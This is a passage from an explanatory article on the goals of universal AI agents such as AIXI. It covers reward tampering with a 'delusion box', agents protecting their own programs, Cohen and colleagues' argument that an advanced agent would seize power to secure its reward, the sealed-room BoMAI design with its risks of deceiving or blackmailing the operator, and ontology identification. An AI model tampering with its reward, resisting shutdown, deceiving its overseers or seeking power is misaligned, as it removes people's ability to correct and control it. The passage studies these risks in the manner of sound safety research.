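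Suppose that an agent's beliefs give probability 1/4 to a history worth 10 and 1/4 to a history worth 2, and that the other half is missing. Suppose also that no possible history is worth less than 2. The first 2 units of utility are certain, so they count in full. The next 8 units have only 1/4 of the probability definitely behind them. The Choquet integral is therefore

$$2 \cdot 1 + 8 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 4.$$

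An ordinary average gives the same result if the missing half all goes to the worst outcome. In general, the integral is the worst-case average over every way of assigning the missing probability.

On the death reading, where stopping is worth $d$, the same beliefs give a value of $3 + d/2$. This is 3 if death is worth 0, and it matches the Choquet integral if death is worth 2. But a designer who wants an agent to accept being switched off once its work is done might make that stopped history worth 10. The value is then 8, which no worst-case calculation can produce. Wyeth and Hutter find the Choquet version easier to approximate by computer under suitable conditions, but it can't represent every goal that the death reading allows.

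### Utility without a maximum

Some natural goals have no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that, under two assumptions, a universal agent can't choose between policies for such goals by comparing expected utility, because the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can calculate. He also assumes that utility is "computably unbounded" from above, which means roughly that a program can find percept sequences with guaranteed utility beyond any chosen limit.

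The earlier example used payoffs chosen to make the expected reward infinite. De Blanc proves that the problem arises for any utility function of this kind. A short program can specify an enormous number, and the largest number that the first $n$ programs can produce exceeds every computable function of $n$ infinitely often. He uses these numbers to build environments that agree with everything the agent has seen and then deliver huge utilities. Infinitely many of these environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility sum, despite their small probability.

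More experience doesn't help, because the construction works from any history the agent has. If utility is also computably unbounded below, a matching result shows that expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. Both results then apply, so expected utility must be undefined.

Utility-based AIXI avoids this problem. With finitely many possible actions and percepts, any utility function that meets Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition has a maximum and a minimum. But someone must choose how value levels off. An agent with utility $1 - 1/(n+1)$ for $n$ paperclips always prefers more paperclips, but it gains less from the second million paperclips than from the second paperclip.

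### Agents that want to know things

Orseau proposed knowledge-seeking agents, which need no teacher and take their utility from their own beliefs. He places them halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI.

The Shannon version gets utility $-\log \xi(e)$ from a percept $e$ to which it had assigned probability $\xi(e)$. With logarithms to base 2, a percept with probability 1/2 is worth 1 bit and a percept with probability 1 is worth 0 bits. The square version gets $-\xi(e)$, which also favors improbable percepts. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), an implementation of such an agent differs from the reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in its utility function.

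Surprise is a good measure of what an agent learns only where nothing is random. Suppose an agent can either watch a fair coin land or open a box. The light in the box is red if environment $q_1$ is the true one, which the agent believes with probability 2/3, and green if $q_2$ is. The last column of the table gives the expected information gain, which is how far the percept will shift the agent's beliefs about its environment on average.

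| | Shannon utility | Square utility | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 1 bit | −0.50 | 0 bits |
| Open the box | 0.92 bits | −0.56 | 0.92 bits |

The Shannon and square agents both prefer the coin, although they can learn nothing from it. Once the box is open, it holds no more surprises, while each coin toss is still worth 1 bit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, describes the Shannon agent as distracted by noise. A third version, the KL knowledge-seeker, maximises information gain and would open the box. In deterministic environments, surprise comes only from ignorance, so the Shannon and KL goals coincide.

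Programs that stop producing output can cause trouble even for agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example in which a Shannon agent fails to seek knowledge because its beliefs are a semimeasure and do not sum to one.

Orseau proved that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a certain class of planning horizons. Roughly, this means that its prospects from its current situation approach those of an agent that has the same goal and already knows the environment. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives this result for the Shannon and square agents in deterministic environments, and a form of asymptotic optimality for the KL agent in general ones. A bad prior can permanently discourage AIXI from exploring, but exploration is a knowledge-seeking agent's only goal. The guarantee is limited, however, because it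 compares the agents only from the current situation. An agent that has destroyed its only laboratory can still satisfy it, provided it learns whatever can still be learned.

### Empowerment

Another goal that needs no teacher is empowerment, which *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes as maximising the mutual information between an agent's actions and future states. The agent tries to ensure that different actions lead to distinguishable outcomes. For example, a room with four doors to four distinguishable places offers 2 bits of empowerment over one move, while a locked cell offers none.

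Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect this to Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Their version of its objective contains expected reward and a penalty for the distance between the agent's predicted policy $\zeta$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They show that the penalty also appears in a formula for "variational" empowerment, a quantity that approximates true empowerment from below:

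$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \text{distance between } \pi^* \text{ and } \zeta.$$

As the agent learns, the distance shrinks to zero and the left side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment and may seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings.

The formula supports a weaker claim than that. When the distance reaches zero, the approximation equals the agent's empowerment in its present situation, which could be the locked cell. This step does not move the agent to a room with more doors. The objective also still includes reward, and Hayashi and Takahashi say the agent eventually collects it as well as AIXI does. If the agent seeks power in the long run, the pursuit of reward may be enough to explain it. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

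### Does this remove the oracle?

With a utility function, the agent doesn't need an external oracle to send it a utility in every cycle. But the utilities must be just as correct, and someone has to make them correct before the agent's first action. A teacher who finds laundry behind the door can withhold the next reward, while whoever wrote the clear-floor test had to think of doors in advance, along with everything else a capable agent might try.

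If nobody has a program that could compute the right rewards for an agent, such as one running a hospital, nobody can write down the right utility function for it either. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that alignment may require a modular utility function that users can specify. Their framework has a place for one, so researchers can study the agent's goal separately from its beliefs and planning. This separation doesn't solve the alignment problem, because the theorem that a best policy exists holds for any continuous utility function, including one that values patients' deaths.

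Knowledge-seekers don't need an oracle, because their goal has no outside standard to get wrong. But the designer can't choose the agent's task, so can't ask it to cure a disease or to stop experimenting on people. The designer still picks the planning horizon and the universal machine behind the prior, and so has some influence over what the agent finds surprising. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist driven only by curiosity could come into conflict with human interests.

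Even when the goal is written into the agent, a function of actions and percepts can refer to a tidy room only through what the camera shows. The cleaning robot would get the same utility from a photograph of a clear floor held in front of its lens as from the clear floor itself. De Blanc calls this way of defining utility perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves.

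## What happens when the agent can influence its own reward signal?

AIXI's definition allows environments in which the agent can alter its own input, as the cleaning robot could with a photograph. If the input includes reward, the agent can collect reward without doing what its designers meant to reward. This is reward tampering, which many papers call wireheading.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled the problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the "inner" environment, which is the ordinary world and returns an observation $o^e_t$. The part $d_t$ is a program that the box runs on that observation, so the agent receives

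$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start, the box passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can replace the box's program with any other. The inner environment has no access to that program.

The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box's existence probable enough for their arguments to hold. They compare four agents that differ only in their utilities and planning horizons. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs.

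| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself observations that pass |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Improbable observations, which rule out environments | Not consistently |

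For the reward-seeking agent, let $p$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, because it pays 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

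$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and an agent that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. A higher honest reward delays the switch but prevents it only if that reward is the maximum possible.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to prefer the box, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps and the box can produce a passing observation in one, reaching the goal is worth $2^{-10}$ and faking it is worth $2^{-1}$. The agent therefore prefers the box if it gives the box a probability of working above $2^{-9}$, or about one in 500.

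A prediction-seeking agent makes many errors while it learns a complicated world, but it stops making them if it programs the box to output the same symbol forever.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It can work out what its own program will make the box show, so watching the output teaches it nothing about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that already knows the true environment, and they conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument depends on the box running a deterministic program. If the box could also use real noise, the agent might prefer it, as the Shannon and square agents preferred to watch a coin.

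The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only its reward, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so blind themselves to it, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to human drug use.

*AIXIjs* includes a small browser demonstration in which an agent moves around a grid. One tile lets the agent modify its sensors. After that, every percept contains a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. This is far more than the agent could get by following the rules. A fixed upper limit on reward would shrink this number, but the agent would still receive the maximum in every cycle after using the tile.

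An agent might also change the rule that calculates reward instead of the input to that rule. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this "reward function tampering". If people train the rule through feedback, the agent might instead influence the feedback so that the updated rule always gives the maximum reward.

### Why a deluded agent would protect itself

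Nothing so far can harm the agent, so it loses nothing by ignoring the world. Ring and Orseau then move the agent's own program into the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. An outside device with unlimited speed runs whatever program is there. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise.

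They compare the two agents in a simplified case where the only possible programs are the original reward-seeking agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. The original can give itself a reward of 1 until the simpleton replaces it, after which the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 while the original program is intact and 0 otherwise. Since the two agents also have the same planning horizon, their best behavior is identical.

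Ring and Orseau prove this only for agents that already know the environment, though they expect learning agents to eventually behave the same way. The result also depends on what the simpleton does. If it left the box's output at 1, the original would lose nothing by letting it take over. This resembles the earlier result about death, where an agent's interest in staying alive depended on how its rewards compared with 0. Even with fewer assumptions, we can draw the weaker conclusion that an agent already receiving the maximum reward can improve its prospects only by making its supply of reward more secure.

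Concern for survival can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict because using the box cuts it off from information it may need to stay safe. It might first find a safe situation, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal without the box. For the prediction-seeking agent, even looking out for danger is risky, because it could wrongly predict what it observes in the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program because it needs the program to learn, but survival alone gives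 it no utility.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

Ring and Orseau start with an agent that has already found the delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for something like it. In their example, the hardest part of the designers' job is already done, because a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The display is almost an external utility oracle, but its number reaches the agent only through the camera and software.

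The agent has to work out what determines its reward. The reward could be the number on the box (the display hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the camera hypothesis). Both hypotheses have predicted every past reward correctly, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. Their relative weights are therefore the same as at the start.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.6. The display hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The reward comes from the camera, so the agent receives 1 and drops the display hypothesis. Any such test would favor the camera hypothesis. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the agent can never separate the message from its referent. An agent could discount the reading from a blocked camera only if the reward were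 evidence about something else. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) develops this idea.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to go on collecting rewards. Suppose that it can earn 0.6 per cycle by improving the world, or 1 per cycle by covering the lens if the camera hypothesis is true, and that the test costs one cycle's reward. With 1,000 cycles left, never testing is worth 600. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%, testing is worth

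$$999 \times (0.01 \cdot 1 + 0.99 \cdot 0.6) \approx 603.$$

The break-even probability is about 0.15%. With only five cycles left, it is 37.5%.

After the test, the best policy is to keep a 1 in front of the camera. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never finish this job. It could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk of interference from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

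A modest hack, such as overwriting the memory cell that holds its reward, is the agent's best plan only if it can also prevent people from undoing the hack. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts suggests that the agent could settle for such a hack. Cohen replies that people would notice and switch the agent off, which would end the supply of reward.

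### The six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not consider the display hypothesis vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
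4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible to gain enough power to secure the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent, here humanity, in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two by construction, at least with a reasonable prior, because it considers every computable hypothesis and its equation includes the value of learning. Designers can build other agents that violate the second, and Cohen says he has designed one.

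Assumption 3 is the most doubtful in theory, because it depends on the agent's prior and on the task. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. "Winning earns reward" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves the planet Earth, a computer and a way to interfere with it, and a chess program has few moves it could use to test which is right. But if an agent already has to understand cameras and computers to do its work, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

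Even AIXI need not satisfy it. In the example above, with Hutter's lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles, the test is worthwhile only if the shortest program for the camera hypothesis is at most 31 bits longer than its rival. That is less than four characters of text, and the choice of universal machine can easily change the gap by more than that. A test that sacrificed less reward would allow a larger gap, and an accident, such as a passer-by blocking the lens, could settle the question without a test.

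The hosts suggest teaching the agent that pieces of paper in front of the lens don't count, for instance with a button that marks a reward as false. But the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button, still fits all the data. Cohen says enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like people to study the idea.

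Assumption 4 fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, as the five-cycle case shows. Assumption 5 is the most doubtful in practice, because it depends on what is possible in the agent's environment. An agent that can only print text for one isolated reader may have no way to gain power. In less restricted settings, nobody knows how much capability a takeover would require. Cohen thinks the necessary level is probably reachable, but finds it plausible that reaching it will take another 80 years.

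He also doesn't expect other advanced agents to keep such an agent in check. His argument assumes that all of them would tamper with their own rewards too, given the chance. In that case, the most capable one could offer to secure everyone's reward at once, and the others would have no reason to refuse.

### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the training methods he has in mind, reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent's policy, strengthening whatever calculations led to the reward. If a cleaning robot sees a sock, picks it up and receives a reward, training strengthens the link between seeing socks and picking them up, but the robot may never think about reward.

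Suppose this robot later discovers a button that sends it reward. A planner that maximises predicted reward would press it. Turner's robot would judge the option by whether it helps tidy socks, because that is what training taught it to value, and pressing the button doesn't help. If it pressed the button by accident during training, the reward would reinforce button-pressing, but the robot might never try the button. An agent could therefore receive high reward for a long time without having reward as its goal.

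This argument does not apply to AIXI, as Turner accepts. AIXI has no separate training process that could leave it with a different goal. If pressing the button has the highest expected total reward, AIXI presses it, whether or not it has ever done so before. Turner objects to treating conclusions about AIXI as predictions about trained systems.

Turner's claim mainly concerns "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly without searching through predicted futures. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes agents that stop learning before deployment from those that continue. Once training ends, reward no longer changes the policy, and the agent only acts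 on what it has learned. If the agent keeps learning, reward continues to shape its goals while it works.

Cohen makes two replies in the Hear This Idea interview. He doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to get it. He also describes an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to find out what each new game rewards, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Whatever that observation is, some physical process delivers it, and a capable agent could interfere with that process. Cohen thinks it matters little whether we call the observation "reward".

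The second reply is stronger, but it covers only agents that keep learning their goals after training, so it doesn't apply to a robot with a settled interest in socks. Cohen would say this robot is certain that reward comes from picking up socks, so assumption 3 fails. He and Turner then agree about what the robot does but disagree about how often training produces such robots.

Human evolution is a test case for the claim that selecting for something produces agents that pursue it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't pursue that as a goal. Cohen answers that evolution optimizes slowly and selects only on what actually happens, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined cases and correct it much sooner.

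Experiments show that trained agents do sometimes tamper with their reward signal. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward signal for relieving a need, with a provable cap on the total reward it could give. The agents could also reset the need themselves. They were trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that falls within the scope of Turner's claim. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and ended their episodes without solving the task, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. The agents did worse with the signal than without it, and a modest penalty for resetting the need got them to solve the task again.

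The result is evidence against the hope that a trained policy will ignore a reward signal it can control. It also shows that the agents weren't behaving like AIXI, since an ideal reward maximiser would have solved the task. It is compatible with Turner's account, on which training strengthens whatever earned reward during exploration. Whether a trained agent tampers with its reward therefore depends on what it tried in training and on whether it chooses actions by predicting reward, rather than following from the definition of reinforcement learning.

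### BoMAI: making outside power useless

Even if an agent maximises reward, designers can try to arrange its situation so that power over the world would not help it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a limited length, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step has a reward of 0. The operator then leaves with whatever they have learned.

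BoMAI could influence the outside world only through the operator, and only after the door has opened. By then it has received all the rewards it was trying to maximise, so a plan to gain power outside would earn it nothing. This design is one way to make assumption 5 fail. BoMAI can still learn from all its earlier episodes, even though it maximises reward only within the current one.

A clock alone would be a weaker safeguard. Cohen points out in the interview that an agent that cares about the next hour might plan to break the clock that marks the end of the hour. The designers would then have to ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, rather than to take over the world.

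#### The memory cell

The two-hypothesis problem still arises in the sealed room. BoMAI might model its reward as either the number the operator enters or the number held in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if the reward is the number in memory, BoMAI could gain by persuading the operator to start a process outside the room that later alters the memory cell.

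Cohen and colleagues address this problem through the prior of their agent, BoMAI. Each of BoMAI's world models is a program with limited memory for its calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells during the episode has a prior weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $0 < \beta < 1$. If $\beta = 1/2$, ten more cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

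A model that takes the reward from the operator can wait until the episode ends to compute changes in the outside world. A model in which the current episode's rewards depend on later outside events must compute those events during the episode, which should require more memory. The prior therefore favors models that give BoMAI no incentive to influence the outside world.

#### What the theorem says

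The paper calls a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the model that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode $i$, which is the only model that it plans with in that episode. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, every } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big) = 1.$$

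Designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. But a severe penalty may slow learning, because the true model also needs memory to represent the room and so loses prior weight.

A separate theorem shows that, in the long run, BoMAI collects at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, and these episodes are more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from them. Their probability falls toward zero over time. The paper also conjectures that BoMAI would become vastly superhuman.

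#### What it assumes about the isolation

The safety theorem rests on several conditions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed. The paper proposes a design that blocks every known way for information to travel.
- The episode ends before the door opens, every time.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer. The paper specifies a local, formally verified operating system with no outside connection.
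- The true environment is among BoMAI's models. To satisfy this, BoMAI has to consider an enormous class of models, which makes it impossible to run in practice.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one.

The last condition is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues support it with an intuition and some indirect evidence. Among the better-scoring programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment, which fits the general idea that larger systems need larger models. But the theorem requires the condition to hold for every sufficiently accurate model, including any that can represent the memory cell using little memory.

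The theorem also covers only the long run. In a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen writes that he suspects the agent is unambitious for its whole life, but that he has shown this only asymptotically, which is why the word is in the title. For the early period, the paper argues informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

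Inside the room, BoMAI still maximises whatever number the operator enters, so it has a reason to give correct answers only as far as the operator can recognise them. It could also try to flatter or deceive the operator. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error, because a deceived operator is not a global catastrophe. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might demand high rewards by threatening damage outside the room, but it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

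## Can the goal refer to the world instead of the agent's inputs?

BoMAI needs a sealed room because its goal is still to maximize a number it receives. A goal about the world might more directly remove the incentive to tamper. If an agent's goal is for diamonds to exist, a false image of a diamond does nothing to achieve it.

The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, uses diamonds as its example because the goal seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition avoids the usual disputes about what people value, but nobody knows how to write it into AIXI.

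### Why "make diamonds" has nowhere to attach

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in actions and output percepts, and they can compute those percepts in any way. One program might simulate every atom in a room, while another looks up camera images in a table. Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a whole universe, in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out what the agent will see next. Designers know what these programs' output means because it has the same format as the camera's signal, but they have no general rule for reading the number of diamonds from a program's memory.

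Suppose an agent has a camera and two buttons, and only two programs are left. In $q_1$, button A makes a diamond and places it in front of the camera, and button B places a photograph of a diamond there. In $q_2$, the buttons do the reverse. Program $q_2$ is one bit longer, so the agent assigns probability 2/3 to $q_1$ and 1/3 to $q_2$.

| | Camera image | Diamonds if $q_1$ is true | Diamonds if $q_2$ is true |
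|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | Diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Press B | Diamond | 0 | 1 |

If the agent presses A, its history is "A, diamond image" under both programs. A utility function of the history assigns each history one value, so $u(\text{A, diamond image})$ is the same whether the agent has made a diamond or put up a photograph. This is true of every such function, and of longer histories as long as the two programs keep producing the same percepts. Pressing the buttons again doesn't help the agent tell the programs apart, because neither program ever makes a wrong prediction and their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3.

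A real agent could walk around the object or scratch it. That would rule out programs in which the object is a flat photograph, but not programs in which it is a fake good enough to pass those tests.

The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence has the same limitation. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) argue that scoring how well an agent would do in reality requires evaluating the environment's history, not just the agent's observations.

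### Mennen's variant: utility over programs

In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed a version of AIXI that does this. It moves the utility inside the sum over programs, where it can depend on the program itself:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \ldots e_m} v(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, including events that the agent never perceives, so $v$ can count diamonds directly. In the two-button example, pressing A has an expected value of $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and pressing B has an expected value of 1/3, so the agent presses A. A third button that only covered the lens with a photograph would be worth 0 under both programs, so an agent with the right $v$ has no reason to use a delusion box.

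The designer has to supply $v$ in advance, and for every program that AIXI considers, $v$ must identify what happens inside it and assign that a value. This requires finding the things that the goal refers to inside the model, which Soares and Fallenstein call the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of things that a model or a goal refers to. Here the goal refers to atoms, while the hypotheses are Turing machines. Mennen's formula uses $v$ but doesn't include a method for constructing it.

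The formula also adds less to the agent's behavior than it seems to. For any $v$, there is a utility function of the history that leads to exactly the same choices. It is the average of $v$ over the programs that remain, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar v(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} w(q \mid h)\; v(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)$$

In the example, $\bar v$ is 2/3 for "A, diamond image" and 1/3 for "B, diamond image", so this agent also presses A. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, because $\bar v$ still assigns 2/3 to pressing A whether or not a diamond exists. That value is an estimate of how many diamonds there are, and the designer needs $v$ to calculate it. The average also requires the exact weights of all the remaining programs, and those weights are incomputable. A designer may therefore be able to write $v$ as an ordinary program even when no program can compute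 $\bar v$.

The utility has to be defined on programs. Programs $q_1$ and $q_2$ give every percept the same probability, so a utility defined on those probabilities would again fail to distinguish the two programs.

A universal agent with a "well-specified" utility function provably never chooses to delude itself. The proof assumes that the designer has identified every program containing a delusion box and assigned a suitably low value to using the box, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The guarantee doesn't hold if the designer overlooks some programs. For example, a designer who wants a princess rescued might describe the right sequence of images and get an agent that rescues a princess in a video game.

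Another objection applies even if $v$ is correct for every program. The agent evaluates $v$ only on its hypotheses, and the real environment may not be one of them. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the problem of an agent inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent. If AIXI existed inside its environment, that environment would be incomputable, so no program could simulate it exactly. The remaining programs would be good approximations for predicting percepts, because programs are eliminated only when they mispredict percepts, but they might still be badly wrong about the number of diamonds.

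### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard's proposal limits the kinds of hypotheses and defines the goal after learning has begun. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from that model. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the model is a "finite stochastic loop program", a kind of program with limited memory that can make random choices. The utility depends on the interaction history and on the history of the model's internal states.

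Hibbard takes the idea from how people judge their own situation. He evaluates his life using his mental model of the world, which he infers from what he sees. When he watches a film, the images update his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

Suppose the agent's model has separate variables for the camera image, whatever covers the lens, and the object on the table. If the utility is 1 when the object is a diamond, covering the lens with a photograph changes the first two variables but not the utility.

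The designer must supply a rule that finds the object variable in a model the agent hasn't learned yet, but doesn't have to evaluate every program. Hibbard accepts that such definitions must rest on some assumptions about the environment. His own 2001 proposal illustrates the danger of a poor rule. He suggested training a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then building an agent to produce as much of this happiness as possible. Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that the agent would manufacture animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard has since acknowledged. The agent would not need to tamper with a sensor, because the fakes would be out in the world.

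The method also depends on an accurate model. If the agent keeps only its most probable model, it treats $q_1$ as certain in the two-button example and counts a full diamond after pressing A, ignoring the 1/3 chance of a photograph. Hibbard argued that the method also works with a mixture of models, which would avoid this mistake. But if each model has only one variable for "object that looks like a diamond", a mixture of them can't distinguish a diamond from a photograph.

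#### When does a goal about states prevent delusion?

Everitt and Hutter put Hibbard's argument into a simple formal version. They split the state of the world $s$ into an inner state $\check s$ and the condition of the agent's sensors $d$. If the utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s \mid a)\; u(\check s),$$

where $B$ is the agent's belief about what the action will lead to. The sensors have dropped out of the formula, so tampering with them gains nothing. (Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from these, though they think a similar argument covers both.)

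A goal about states is not enough, because the sensors are part of the world's state. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a utility function equal to the reward that the sensors report. This is a valid function of the state, but an agent with this goal gets the highest utility by fixing its sensors at the maximum. The designer therefore has to identify which parts of the state belong to the sensors and keep them out of the goal.

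They also consider a designer who can do this only approximately. If the condition of the sensors can change the utility of any inner state by at most $\epsilon$, the agent can gain at most $\epsilon$ from deluding itself. One way to keep $\epsilon$ small is to divide the description of the world into many short, overlapping pieces, score each piece by the same rule, and add up the scores. A utility function might count diamonds across the whole world this way. Faking the camera image would change only the few pieces that describe the camera, so it would add little to the total. But this method requires the agent's description of the world to be laid out roughly like the world itself, and AIXI's definition doesn't ensure that.

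### What happens when the agent's model changes

A designer could avoid searching through unknown programs by fixing the format of the hypotheses in advance. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent, "AIXI-atomic", whose designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of atoms, in which each carbon atom is labeled with the number 6 and has a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. It works on every hypothesis because they all use the same format.

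The real universe doesn't consist of indivisible atoms. When AIXI-atomic observes the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis it can form is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

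Soares describes what happens if the agent adopts the better theory but keeps its old counting rule. The new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but nothing that the rule counts as a carbon atom, so every outcome has the same utility under that theory. Suppose the agent gives this theory a probability of 99.9% and gives 0.1% to a theory in which indivisible carbon atoms are hidden somewhere. A factory that would make a million real diamonds has an expected utility of 0, because the rule doesn't count them. A plan that would make one diamond under the unlikely theory has an expected utility of 0.001, so the agent chooses that plan.

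#### De Blanc's method

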